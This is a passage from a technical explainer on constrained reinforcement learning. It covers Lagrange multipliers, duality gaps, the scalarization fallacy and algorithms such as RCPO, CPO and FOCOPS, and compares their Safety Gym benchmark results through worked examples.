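The excess cost, max(C − b, 0), is never negative, so requiring its average to be 0 means that C must stay within b with probability one. Training allows a small tolerance ε, so the average excess can be at most ε. Setting ν = b in the formula for CVaR shows that the mean cost over the worst fraction α of episodes is then at most b + ε/α. With a budget of 5, the erratic policy has an average excess of 0.95.

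To judge whether an action risks exceeding the budget, the agent needs to know the costs so far. Moghimi and Ávila Pires therefore add a number called the *stock* to the state. It starts at −b and rises with every cost, so if it ends above 0, it equals the excess over the budget. One part of the agent learns the whole distribution of future costs, not just the mean, and uses it to estimate the expected excess after each action. The training algorithm multiplies that estimate by a weight called a *Lagrange multiplier* and subtracts the result from the reward. The threshold ε and the problem determine the multiplier, which rises when the average excess in sampled episodes is above ε and falls when it is below. Training uses random budgets between 0 and 30, so a user can choose the budget later without retraining.

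They tested the method in Safety Gymnasium, a newer suite similar to Safety Gym, where the usual limit on mean cost is 25. On one driving task, CarGoal1, they also trained versions that constrain either the excess or the mean. All figures come from trained policies, over five training runs and 1,000 test episodes for each.

| Constraint | Budgets in training | Return | Mean cost | Episodes over 25 | Mean cost of those episodes |
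|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excess | Random | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% | 31.4 |
| Mean | Random | 34.0 | 24.4 | 36.4% | 46.0 |
| Excess | 25 only | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% | 33.3 |
| Mean | 25 only | 36.8 | 21.1 | 32.6% | 53.6 |

The agents with a limit on the mean met that limit but still went over 25 in about a third of episodes. With random budgets, constraining the excess instead reduced the return by 2% and cut the average excess from about 7.6 to 0.6. With a fixed budget, it reduced the return by 18% and nearly eliminated violations. The amount by which the stricter constraint lowers the return therefore depends a good deal on how one trains the agent.

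Moghimi and Ávila Pires's agent had higher returns than established methods on all 16 navigation tasks and matched or beat them on six tasks with speed limits. The comparisons slightly favor their agent because they chose the best of four budgets for each task after training, and because its design differs from the other methods' in more than the constraint. They also have no proof that training finds an optimal or feasible policy.

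Another experiment set separate budgets for three kinds of harm on a harder driving task. With all three budgets at 0, the mean total cost was still 4.3 and the return was about zero. It is unclear whether training failed to find a harmless policy or none exists.

### When no policy qualifies

A constrained problem has no solution if no policy satisfies the constraint, whereas under a composite objective some policy always scores best, however much harm it does. The designer can learn from this that the constraint cannot be met, but only if someone notices that the problem is infeasible. An algorithm that raises the penalty for as long as the constraint is violated will keep raising it indefinitely if no policy is feasible.

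With one limit on expected cost and known transition probabilities, it is straightforward to check whether any policy meets the limit. The designer ignores the reward, finds the policy with the lowest expected cost, and compares that cost with the threshold. With several costs, each limit may be achievable alone but not together with the others, so the designer has to check whether any x satisfies all the conditions of the linear program at once. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post on the theory, points out that this is still a linear problem, which computers can generally solve fast.

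Whether the problem is feasible depends on where episodes start. Suppose a robot that starts in the middle of a dangerous patch incurs a cost of at least 3 on its way out, and a robot that starts elsewhere can avoid all cost. With a threshold of 1 on the average cost, the problem is feasible if at most a third of episodes start in the patch. If each starting state had to meet the threshold separately, a single possible start in the patch would make the problem infeasible.

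The starting distribution also determines which policies are feasible, as a two-state example from the blog post shows when restated in terms of costs. In the left state, the agent can stay, with no reward or cost, or move right, with a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. In the right state, it can only stay, with a reward of 1 and a cost of −1. Only the first step counts, and the limit on expected cost is 0. If two thirds of episodes start on the left, the best policy moves right half the time, which makes the expected cost exactly 0. If every episode starts on the left, the same policy has an expected cost of 0.5 and exceeds the limit.

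In an ordinary Markov decision process, one policy is best from every starting state. Tercan and Ozay stress that constrained Markov decision processes (CMDPs) lack this property. A hospital's policy could therefore stop being optimal if its mix of patients changed. Tercan and Ozay derive upper bounds on the return possible under a new starting distribution, so that a designer can judge whether to solve the problem again.

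Checking becomes much harder if the policy must be deterministic, never choosing at random. There are good reasons to require determinism. McMahan gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random, and the blog post mentions that random decisions are hard to explain.

The blog post proves the hardness by turning the Hamiltonian cycle problem into a feasibility problem. The Hamiltonian cycle problem is to decide whether a map of one-way roads has a round trip that visits every city exactly once. In the feasibility problem, cities are states and roads are actions. The agent starts at home and earns 1 point each time it leaves, with a discount factor of 1/2. A deterministic policy always takes the same road out of a given city. It scores 1/(1 − 2^−m) if it returns home after m steps, and 1 if it never returns. With four cities, a full tour scores 16/15, a loop of three cities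 8/7 and a loop of two 4/3. Two constraints require the score to be at least 16/15 and at most 16/15. A deterministic policy that meets both must return home after exactly four steps. It cannot repeat a city on the way, because it would then keep going round a smaller loop and never reach home. Any fast way to check whether a feasible deterministic policy exists would therefore solve the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is NP-hard. Randomised policies avoid this difficulty because they can reach 16/15 by mixing short loops with routes that never return.

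Finding a feasible deterministic policy is hard with just two limits on expected cost, and McMahan notes that it is also hard with a single chance constraint. Finding the best deterministic policy is already hard with one limit on expected cost, so his algorithm approximates it. The algorithm adds to the state the amount of reward that the agent still has to collect, rounds that amount to keep the number of states manageable, and looks for the lowest-cost way to collect it. In polynomial time, it finds a deterministic policy with nearly the best possible return under a limit on expected cost, an almost-sure limit or an anytime limit. It does not cover chance constraints, because even approximate solutions to them are provably hard to find.

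## When a weight and a threshold choose the same policy

Every policy that a weight selects also solves some constrained problem. Suppose π maximises J_r − w·J_c, and the designer sets the threshold at π's own cost. Another policy that met this threshold with a higher return would also score higher than π under the weight, which is impossible because π has the maximum score. But if a hospital or a regulator supplies the threshold first, there may be no weight that selects the same policy, or many other policies may score equally high under the right weight.

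### The Lagrangian

The usual tool for getting from a threshold to a weight is the *Lagrangian*:

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ·(J_c(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

It takes away λ for each unit of cost above the threshold and adds λ for each unit below it. For a fixed λ, the term λ·d is the same for every policy, so maximising L amounts to maximising the composite objective with w = λ. (With several costs, each constraint has its own multiplier.)

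Let g(λ) be the highest value of L that any policy reaches. A feasible policy loses nothing and may gain something, so its L is at least its return. It follows that g(λ) is never below P*, the best return of any feasible policy. The lowest of these upper bounds is

D* = the minimum over λ ≥ 0 of g(λ)

A λ that attains this minimum is an optimal multiplier, λ*, and the difference D* − P* is the *duality gap*.

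If the gap is zero, the best feasible policy π* satisfies

P* = g(λ*) ≥ L(π*, λ*) = P* − λ*·(J_c(π*) − d) ≥ P*

The chain starts and ends with the same number, so both inequalities hold with equality. Therefore π* maximises the composite objective with weight λ*, and either λ* is 0 or the cost of π* is exactly d. If no other policy ties with π*, training with w = λ* gives the constrained optimum.

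In one example where a weight and a threshold agree, a robot chooses a speed v between 0 and 1, with a reward of v and a cost of v². If the cost can be at most 0.25, the best speed is 0.5. If the cost is instead subtracted from the reward with a weight w of at least 0.5, the best speed is 1/(2w), so w = 1 also gives 0.5, and no other speed ties with it. This matching weight is the constraint's Lagrange multiplier, λ*. Raising the threshold slightly raises the best return by about λ* times the increase.

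Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, prove a general version of this result for constrained training in machine learning. They minimise a loss, which corresponds to a negative reward, while keeping another quantity under a limit. If both are convex functions of the designer's choice, and the solution is an interior point with a Lagrange multiplier, that multiplier is a correct weight. A function is convex if a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph. The robot example qualifies because −v and v² are both convex in v.

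### Points that no weight reaches

The three doses from the first section do not qualify. Suppose the doctor has to give every patient the same dose. With a toxicity threshold of 0.25, the low and medium doses are feasible, and medium is better because it helps 45% of patients instead of 30%. With a weight, the scores are

low: 0.30 − 0.05w
medium: 0.45 − 0.20w
high: 0.80 − 0.40w

The medium dose beats the low dose only if w is below 1, and it beats the high dose only if w is above 1.75, so no weight makes it the best choice. The high dose is best for every w below 10/7 (about 1.43), and the low dose is best for every w above that.

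On a graph with toxicity along the bottom and benefit up the side, the medium dose lies below the straight line from the low dose to the high dose. At a toxicity of 0.20, that line has a benefit of 0.514, while the medium dose has 0.45. Under a weighted sum, points that tie lie on a straight line with slope w, and the best dose is the first point such a line touches as it slides down from above. Because the medium dose is below the line joining the other two, the sliding line always touches low or high first. The dual value D* is 0.586 and P* is 0.45, a gap of 0.136.

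Even when the gap is positive, a weight and a threshold can choose the same policy. For any threshold from 0.05 up to just under 0.20, the low dose is the best feasible one, and a weight of 2 also picks it. Only thresholds between 0.20 and 0.40 have no matching weight.

One might hope that this comes from having only three options, but the same thing can happen with a continuous choice. Ramirez and colleagues use the problem

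minimise cos x subject to sin x ≤ ε, for x between 0 and π/2

As x grows, cos x falls and sin x rises, so the best feasible x is the largest one, where sin x = ε. For ε = 0.5, that is x = π/6. With a weight c, we instead minimise cos x + c·sin x. This function is concave over the whole range, so its minimum is always at an endpoint.

| Weight c | Best x | Loss, cos x | Constrained quantity, sin x (limit 0.5) |
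|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | π/2 | 0 | 1 |
| Exactly 1 | 0 or π/2 | 1 or 0 | 0 or 1 |
| Above 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| None (constrained optimum) | π/6 | 0.866 | 0.5 |

Setting the slope of cos x + λ·sin x to zero at x = π/6 still gives a multiplier, λ = ε/√(1 − ε²), or 0.577. But the zero slope there marks a maximum. With c = 0.577, the weighted loss is 1 at x = 0, 1.155 at x = π/6 and 0.577 at x = π/2, so the constrained optimum has the highest weighted loss in the whole range.

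Ramirez and colleagues explain that a weighted sum reaches only the trade-offs on the *convex envelope*, the boundary formed by stretching a string around the favourable side of the achievable points. They add that a designer can't easily check in advance whether the desired trade-off is on it. Checking requires knowing the trade-off curve around the threshold, which means solving the constrained problem first.

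### What mixing repairs

Now let the doctor mix doses, so that chance decides which dose each patient gets. If a fraction p of patients get the high dose and the rest get the low one, mean toxicity is 0.05 + 0.35p. This reaches 0.25 at p = 4/7. Mean benefit is then 0.30 + 0.50 × 4/7, or about 0.586, well above the medium dose's 0.45. It also equals D*, so the gap has closed. (Mixing medium and high does worse, at 0.5375.)

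Moving along the line from the low dose to the high dose gains 10/7, or about 1.43, units of benefit per unit of toxicity. Raising the threshold from 0.25 to 0.26 would therefore help another 1.43% of patients. This rate is the same at every threshold between 0.05 and 0.40, so a doctor who thinks a unit of toxicity outweighs 1.43 units of benefit should want the low dose for everyone, and one who thinks it is less bad than that should want the high dose for everyone. Only a doctor who weighs the two exactly equally would accept the mixture based on this trade-off alone. Anyone who insists on 0.25 must have some other reason, such as a rule or a promise to patients.

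If the toxicity limit is promised to each patient, the mixture violates it, because patients assigned the high dose have a 40% chance of serious toxicity. The threshold then applies to each dose separately, so the medium dose is again the right choice, and no weight produces that choice.

For limits on an expected cost, mixing works just as well in problems with many steps. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that the gap is zero if rewards and costs are bounded and some policy keeps every cost strictly below its threshold (Slater's condition). The result isn't obvious, because return and cost are complicated functions of the action probabilities. Averaging two policies' action probabilities in every state can produce a policy that reaches states where neither spends much time.

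The proof averages visit counts instead, the x(s, a) of the linear program in the previous section. Let P(d) be the best return with threshold d, and take the best policies for two thresholds, d_1 and d_2. A weighted average of their visit counts still matches arrivals to visits in every state, so some policy produces it. Return and cost are linear in the counts, so this policy earns the average of the two returns at no more than the average of the two thresholds. Hence, for every μ between 0 and 1,

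P(μ·d_1 + (1 − μ)·d_2) ≥ μ·P(d_1) + (1 − μ)·P(d_2)

The curve of best returns therefore has no dents like the one around the medium dose. A straight line can touch the curve from above at any threshold that satisfies Slater's condition, and the slope of that line is λ*.

The same reasoning explains why the sine and cosine example is compatible with the theorem. In that example, the designer must pick a single x. If only averages mattered, tossing a coin between x = 0 and x = π/2 would give sin x and cos x a mean of 0.5 each, which is much better than the cos x of 0.866 at π/6.

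### What zero duality gap leaves out

Paternain and colleagues conclude that weights and thresholds give the same set of best trade-offs, but they say the relationship between a particular threshold and its weight is not simple. The theorem doesn't help in guessing the right weight, which depends on transition probabilities the agent doesn't know at the start. Evaluating g(λ) for even one λ means solving a whole reinforcement learning problem.

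The result also covers all randomised policies, but real agents choose from a narrower set. For neural networks, the resulting gap can be small. Suppose the network can imitate any policy so closely that, in every state, the differences in action probabilities add up to at most ε. Paternain and colleagues show that the visit frequencies then differ by at most ε/(1 − γ) in total. With γ = 0.99, an ε of 0.001 allows a difference of 0.1, so long horizons require much closer imitation. Deterministic policies have no such guarantee, as the gap of 0.136 for fixed doses shows.

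The proof also requires expected costs to be calculated under one fixed set of transition probabilities. *Robust* versions of the problem require a policy to do well under the worst transition probabilities in some range. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example where this requirement makes the gap positive. The gap vanishes when the range shrinks to a single value. Averaging fails in the robust case because the worst transition probabilities can differ between policies, so there is no common set of visit counts to average.

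*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that limits on each state need a separate multiplier for each state, and infinitely many if the states are continuous. A single shared multiplier would penalize cost at the same rate everywhere, however hard the limit is to meet in a given state.

### The right weight can leave a tie

Even in an ordinary CMDP with a zero gap, the right weight may not be enough to find the right policy. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* calls the belief that it is enough the "scalarization fallacy". The paper's two-state problem from the previous section is a counterexample. In it, moving from left to right has reward 1 and cost 1, starting on the right has reward 1 and cost −1, and the expected cost must not exceed 0.

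Suppose 75% of episodes start on the left, and let p be the probability of staying there. Then

J_r = 0.75·(1 − p) + 0.25
J_c = 0.75·(1 − p) − 0.25

The limit requires p to be at least 2/3. Return falls as p rises, so the best feasible policy stays with probability exactly 2/3 and has a return of 0.5. The composite objective is

J_r − w·J_c = 0.75·(1 − p)·(1 − w) + 0.25·(1 + w)

| Weight w | Best policy in the left state | Return | Expected cost (limit 0) |
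|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Always move | 1 | 0.5 |
| Exactly 1 | Any | 0.25 to 1 | −0.25 to 0.5 |
| Above 1 | Always stay | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| None (constrained optimum) | Stay with probability 2/3 | 0.5 | 0 |

At w = 1, p cancels out, so every policy scores 0.5. This equals the best feasible return, so the duality gap is zero and 1 is the optimal multiplier. But an algorithm that maximises the composite objective with w = 1 may output the policy that always moves, which breaks the limit, or the one that always stays, which gives up half the return. The dose mixture has the same problem at w = 10/7, where the low dose, the high dose and every mixture of the two score the same.

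The constrained optimum π* must be random when every deterministic policy is either infeasible or worse. With a fixed weight on risk, the problem is an ordinary Markov decision process, which always has an optimal deterministic policy. So at the right weight, some deterministic policy ties with π*.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a less artificial case. A robot has to monitor two regions, spending at least a third of its time in each, and should otherwise spend as much time as possible at a base between them. From the base it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to base. If the robot always chooses between its two available actions with a fair coin, it spends a third of its time in each place, which is optimal.

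The robot now receives a reward of 1 at the base and a weight of λ for time in either region. If λ is below 1, staying in a region is never worthwhile, so the robot is at the base half the time and cannot spend the required third of its time in each region. If λ is above 1, its best policy is to go to one region and stay there. If λ is 1, all policies tie. Unequal weights make things worse because the robot then neglects the region with the lower weight.

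The difficulty extends beyond safety constraints. *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy et al., 2021) studies *convex MDPs*, in which the objective is any convex function of how often the agent visits each state and takes each action. Examples include constrained problems and pure exploration, where the agent should spread its visits as evenly as possible. The paper shows that for some convex MDPs, no fixed reward has exactly the same set of best policies.

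Their solution is to keep changing the reward. In each round, one player sets a reward based on the visits so far, and another solves the resulting ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The average of the visit frequencies approaches the optimum, even if no single round produces a good policy. After K rounds, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√K. In the dose example, suitable rounds would select the high dose four times for every three low doses. A doctor could reproduce the average by picking one of those rounds at random for each patient and giving the dose it selected.

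### One objective with the worst weight

*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* compares the tie with rock-paper-scissors. Every strategy does equally well on average against an opponent who plays all three moves at random, but only random play can't be exploited if the opponent can change strategy afterwards. In the two-state problem, all policies tie at w = 1, but only p = 2/3 keeps its score of 0.5 if an opponent can then choose a new λ to lower L. If p is smaller, the cost is over the limit and the opponent can raise λ. If p is larger, the opponent can set λ to 0, which removes the credit for unused cost and leaves a return below 0.5.

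This suggests a single objective that does settle the tie:

maximise over π the minimum over λ in W of L(π, λ)

where W is a range of weights. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, state that under Slater's condition this is equivalent to the constrained problem for any closed, bounded and convex set W of non-negative weights that contains an optimal multiplier. Their proof establishes that the best value is the same. Whether the best policies are the same depends on W, as the two-state problem shows.

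| Range W | Policies with the best worst-case score |
|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | Stay with probability 2/3 |
| 0 to 1 | Stay with any probability up to 2/3 |
| 1 to 2 | Stay with any probability from 2/3 upwards |

All three ranges contain the optimal multiplier, 1, and all three have a best score of 0.5. But if W stops at 1, the policies that break the limit still tie with the correct one, and if W starts at 1, the overcautious policies do. A range from 0 to some Λ above λ* avoids both ties, as does the large set of weights that Liu and colleagues suggest as an example.

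With that range, the worst weight is Λ for a policy over the threshold and 0 for any other. The objective therefore simplifies to

maximise J_r(π) − Λ·max(J_c(π) − d, 0)

which is a penalty on the excess alone. Ramirez and colleagues explicitly exempt penalties of this kind from their criticism, because they penalise violations of the constraint and leave everything below the limit alone.

Such a penalty can even select the medium dose. If the doctor must give everyone one dose, only the high dose exceeds 0.25, and its score is 0.80 − 0.15Λ. The medium dose incurs no penalty and scores 0.45, so it has the highest score once Λ is above 0.35/0.15, or about 2.33. If mixing is possible and the penalty applies to mean toxicity, any Λ above 1.43 selects the mixture with 4/7 of patients on the high dose. In the sine and cosine example with ε = 0.5, any coefficient above 1.73 on the excess selects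 π/6. In all three cases, raising the coefficient further doesn't change the final answer, which is a considerable advantage over a weight that has to be exactly right.

However, this single objective is no longer a sum of rewards for individual steps. Whether a patient's toxicity counts against the policy depends on how many other patients the policy harms. The doctor can't score one treatment at a time, because the limit of 0.25 applies to a probability rather than a single outcome. That probability has to be estimated first, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm has no step for estimating it.

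### Putting the weight or the budget in the state

Another remedy keeps the step-by-step rewards and gives the agent more information. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues add the multiplier to the state. During training, the agent learns what to do in every state for many values of λ, each time with the ordinary reward r − λ·(c − d). When the trained agent is at work, λ keeps changing after each period of operation:

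new λ = max(0, λ + η·(average cost in the period − d))

where η is a small step size. (Many training algorithms use a similar rule to find a multiplier, but here the updates continue after training has ended.)

In the dose example with one patient per period, the agent gives the high dose when λ is below 10/7 and the low dose when it is above. The high dose raises λ by 0.15η on average and the low dose lowers it by 0.20η. For λ to stay near 10/7, these changes have to cancel, so the fraction f of patients who get the high dose must satisfy 0.15f = 0.20(1 − f), which gives f = 4/7. The agent reaches the correct mixture without randomizing because λ reflects past toxicity and determines which dose the next patient gets.

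Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the long-run average cost meets the limit with probability one, and that the long-run expected reward falls short of the optimum by at most η·B²/2, where B is the largest possible difference between a single cost and its threshold. The proof assumes Slater's condition and that the average cost in each period is an unbiased estimate of the current policy's cost. In the dose example, B is 0.75, so with η = 0.1 the loss of benefit is at most 0.028.

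The guarantee holds only while λ keeps being updated. Freezing λ at any moment leaves an agent that gives everyone the low dose or everyone the high dose, depending on which it was choosing at the time. The guarantee also applies only to an infinitely long run, so the agent can still exceed the risk limit in a given month.

Designers can instead put the budget itself in the state. *Saute RL* (2022) does this to meet limits in almost every episode, using the kind of running account described in the previous section for Wachi and colleagues. Such an agent doesn't need to randomise, but it solves a stricter problem than one that limits only the mean. In the two-state problem with a budget of 0 for each episode, an agent that starts on the left can never move, and the average return is 0.25 instead of 0.5.

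The agent can match the constrained optimum if the account carries over from one episode to the next. Each start on the right adds a credit of 1, and the agent uses one credit to move whenever it starts on the left and has any. A quarter of episodes start on the right and three quarters on the left, so in the long run the agent moves in one third of its left starts, which is the optimal fraction under the constraint. The total cost over all episodes so far never exceeds 0.

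These constructions bear on the *reward hypothesis* in the blog post's title, Rich Sutton's proposal that any goal can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. The blog post concludes that CMDPs make the hypothesis look limited, but its proof applies only to Markov decision processes with the same states and actions as the original problem. If the state also records past costs, step-by-step rewards are enough to train the policy, although someone still has to set the cost threshold.

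## Algorithms that enforce a constraint by adjusting a penalty

A designer cannot calculate in advance the penalty weight that matches a given threshold, so most constrained algorithms start with a guess, usually zero, and adjust it during training by comparing the agent's measured cost with the threshold.

### The primal-dual algorithm

The basic version repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy and record its rewards and costs.
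2. Estimate the average cost per episode, J_c.
3. Replace λ with max(0, λ + η·(J_c − d)), where η is a step size.
4. Improve the policy for a while on the reward r − λ·c, then return to step 1.

In optimisation theory, the policy is the primal variable and the multiplier is the dual variable, hence the name *primal-dual*. The Lagrangian falls by J_c − d for each unit increase in λ, so step 3 is a small descent step towards D*, the lowest upper bound from the previous section.

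The robot that chooses a speed v, with reward v and cost v², illustrates the rule. Its cost limit is 0.25. For a given λ, its best speed is 1/(2λ), capped at 1, and the correct multiplier is 1. Suppose λ starts at 0, η is 2, and the robot fully optimizes its speed before each update.

| Update | λ before | Speed | Cost | Cost minus limit | λ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | +0.750 | 1.500 |
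| 2 | 1.500 | 0.333 | 0.111 | −0.139 | 1.222 |
| 3 | 1.222 | 0.409 | 0.167 | −0.083 | 1.057 |

The first update raises λ too far because the robot was far over the limit. The robot is then slower than it needs to be, so the next two updates lower λ. The next speed is 0.473, close to the optimum of 0.5.

When η = 0, λ stays at its starting value. Ramirez and colleagues point out that a fixed penalty is this special case. If the designer started at λ = 1.5 and set η to 0, the robot would keep driving at 0.333. With a positive η, the algorithm can start from the same guess and correct it using the measured cost.

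### Oscillation and damping

A large step size can keep λ from settling. With η = 5 in the same example, λ jumps to 3.75 after the first update, drifts down, and ends up alternating between about 0.8 and 1.5, while the cost alternates between about 0.39 and 0.11. These costs average exactly 0.25, so the robot meets its limit on average, but every second policy exceeds it.

In real training, a neural network needs many updates to respond to a new penalty, and λ keeps rising until the cost falls to the limit. λ is therefore at its highest when the cost reaches the limit, so the policy becomes too cautious and the cost keeps falling. λ then decreases until the cost is back at the limit, and by then the penalty is too weak to keep the cost from exceeding it.

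Engineers who design thermostats and cruise controls know this pattern. The basic multiplier is a running sum of past violations, which they call *integral control*, and the usual cure is to add a term for the present violation. Writing e for J_c − d, a *PI controller* (proportional-integral) sets

λ = max(0, K_P·e + K_I·(sum of every e so far))

where K_P and K_I are constants. Take K_I = 1 and K_P = 2, and suppose that the violation shrinks from 0.4 to 0.1 between two updates while the running sum goes from 1.0 to 1.1. Integral control alone would still be raising the penalty. The PI controller lowers it from 1.8 to 1.3, so the pressure eases before the cost reaches the limit. A *PID controller* adds a derivative term, which responds to how fast the cost is changing and can slow a rising cost that is still under the limit.

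Achiam (2021), in *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested these controllers in Safety Gym. In a task where a four-legged robot presses buttons, proportional control damped the swings in both cost and return. Under integral control alone, a high learning rate for the multiplier made the penalty oscillate extremely and lowered the return.

With damping, the algorithm can also reach solutions that no fixed weight can. In the sine and cosine problem of the previous section, the constrained optimum at π/6 has the highest weighted loss in the range, so an optimiser that minimises the weighted loss moves away from it. Ramirez and colleagues found that the undamped algorithm either circled the solution or got stuck at an endpoint. With a PI controller and enough damping, it converged to the constrained optimum at every limit they tried.

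The proportional term works like an extra penalty of (K_P/2)·(sin x − ε)² on any departure from the limit. At π/6, the weighted loss curves downwards by about 1.15 and the extra penalty curves upwards by 0.75·K_P. Any K_P above about 1.54 therefore turns the maximum there into a minimum, though K_P is another number to tune. Ramirez and colleagues used the equivalent of 12.

### RCPO, CPO and FOCOPS

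Agents with long tasks usually learn with a *critic*, a second network that predicts how much reward will follow from each state. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (RCPO; Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) trains the critic on the penalised reward r − λ·c, so its prediction combines future reward and penalties in one number. The critic changes fastest, the policy more slowly and λ slowest, so the slower parts stay nearly fixed while the faster ones adjust.

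A critic of this kind needs costs that add up step by step, but some constraints, such as a limit on the probability of a crash, don't have that form. Tessler and colleagues therefore use a discounted sum of costs to guide the policy, and adjust the penalty weight λ using the original constraint. They prove that training converges to a feasible policy if every policy that locally minimizes this sum is feasible. The proof doesn't show that the final policy is the best feasible one, or that the policies used during training are feasible.

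Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, or CPO, wanted every policy during training to come close to meeting the limit. CPO does not carry a multiplier from one update to the next. At each update it solves a small constrained problem near the current policy π_k and works out the penalty afresh:

maximise the average of A(s, a)
subject to J_c(π_k) + (average of A_c(s, a))/(1 − γ) ≤ d
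and KL(π, π_k) ≤ δ

A(s, a) is the *advantage*, the amount by which the expected return from taking action a in state s exceeds the current policy's average return from that state, and A_c is the same quantity for cost. The states come from runs of the current policy and the actions from the proposed policy, so the agent can estimate both averages without running the proposed policy. KL measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ, and δ keeps that difference small enough for the estimates to stay accurate.

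The resulting guarantee is

J_c(new policy) ≤ d + √(2δ)·γ·ε_c/(1 − γ)²

where ε_c is the largest change in expected future cost, over all states, from taking one action under the new policy instead of the old one. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε_c = 0.1, the permitted excess is 140. If each step costs at most 1, the total discounted cost cannot exceed 100 under any policy, so in this case the guarantee excludes nothing. Achiam and colleagues also derive an update that never breaks the limit if it starts from a feasible policy, but its steps are too small for practical use.

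In practice, CPO only approximately solves the small optimization problem at each update. Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020), in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, attribute its errors to limited samples, linear and quadratic approximations, and an indirect method for inverting a matrix with as many rows as the network has parameters. These errors can push a policy over the limit, and CPO then needs further updates to bring it back.

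Their own algorithm, FOCOPS, avoids the last two sources of error. It first writes down the ideal new policy without asking whether the network can represent it:

new probability of a in s ∝ old probability × exp[(A(s, a) − λ·A_c(s, a))/τ]

and then trains the network to imitate that policy. Suppose an agent takes a short route or a long one with equal probability, and the short route has a reward advantage of 1 and a cost advantage of 1, with −1 for both on the long route. With τ = 1 and λ = 0, the probability of the short route rises to 88%. With λ = 2 it falls to 12%. The constant τ controls how far one update goes, and Zhang and colleagues keep it fixed. They adjust λ with the primal-dual rule, so FOCOPS combines CPO's small, local updates with a multiplier that remembers earlier violations. They report better performance than CPO on simulated robots.

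CPO's update remains in use as a starting point, for example in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026).

### The Safety Gym results

Ray and colleagues compared the two families in 2019 on Safety Gym, whose main suite has 18 environments that combine three robots, three tasks (reach a goal, press a button, push a box) and two densities of hazards. Each episode lasts 1,000 steps, and the limit was an average of 25 unsafe steps per episode. The wheeled and sliding robots trained for 10 million steps and the four-legged one, Doggo, trained for 100 million, with three random seeds per environment.

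The experiments built on PPO and TRPO, two standard training methods that keep each new policy close to the last. The "Lagrangian" versions add a primal-dual multiplier. All figures are relative to plain PPO. Violation is the amount by which the final policy's average cost exceeds 25, divided by the same amount for PPO. Cost rate is measured over the whole of training.

| Method | Return | Cost rate | Violation |
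|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.004 | 1.132 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.646 | 0.593 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.245 | 0.026 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.265 | 0.018 |

The multiplier methods nearly met the limit but gave up most of the return. CPO kept most of the return but removed only about 40% of the excess cost. Ray and colleagues blamed approximation errors for the remaining excess. They noted that this result contradicted the original CPO paper and inferred that its test environments were easier. They tuned every method by hand and warned that the scores may not be the best each method could achieve.

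The averages also obscure the failure of PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian on Doggo. Their normalised returns were 0.0 and 0.054, although the unconstrained methods had learned to walk. An agent can meet most safety limits without making any progress on its task.

CPO's rank depends on how the agents are compared. Ray and colleagues rank every agent that exceeds the cost limit below every agent that meets it, which puts CPO behind both Lagrangian methods. This rule assumes that meeting the limit matters more than the trade-off between return and cost. Scoring the same results by return minus cost rate would put CPO first at 0.138, ahead of TRPO at 0.090 and TRPO-Lagrangian at 0.066.

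They chose the cost rate to measure harm during training because it counts every unsafe step, including those within the limit, and allows a rough comparison between runs of different lengths. With 1,000-step episodes, a rate of 0.025 means the average training episode met the limit. They acknowledge that a run whose cost varies widely can have the same rate as a steady one, and that a very long run can dilute early harm.

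Achiam's thesis later presented the PID controllers as a response to CPO's shortcomings in Safety Gym. *Clipped-Objective Policy Gradients for Pessimistic Policy Optimization* (2023) ran RCPO there with three policy-update rules and a cost limit of half the unconstrained agent's cost. All three reached the limit at about the same rate, but one earned more reward, so the amount of reward a constraint appears to sacrifice depends partly on the policy-update rule. Moghimi and Ávila Pires's multiplier-trained agents also met the limit on mean cost in a driving task from the newer Safety Gymnasium suite.

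The 2019 figures do not show that a constraint works better than a fixed penalty, because the experiment compared agents trained with a cost signal to plain PPO and TRPO, which received none.

### Adjusted and fixed penalties compared

Tessler and colleagues compared RCPO with fixed penalty weights of 0, 0.00001, 0.1 and 100 on six simulated robots. Average torque had to stay below 25% to protect the motors. The table shows RCPO alongside the fixed weight that earned the most reward within that limit.

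| Robot | Best fixed weight within the limit | Torque and reward, fixed | Torque and reward, RCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 100 | 2.4%, 11.7 | 24.0%, 72.7 |
| Walker2d | 0 | 24.6%, 3,364.1 | 25.2%, 591.6 |
| Hopper | 0.1 | 15.7%, 865.9 | 26.0%, 1,138.5 |
| Humanoid | None | – | 24.3%, 606.1 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.1 | 13.9%, −0.4 | 26.7%, 1,547.1 |
| Ant | 0.1 | 16.6%, 1,012.2 | 15.2%, 1,031.5 |

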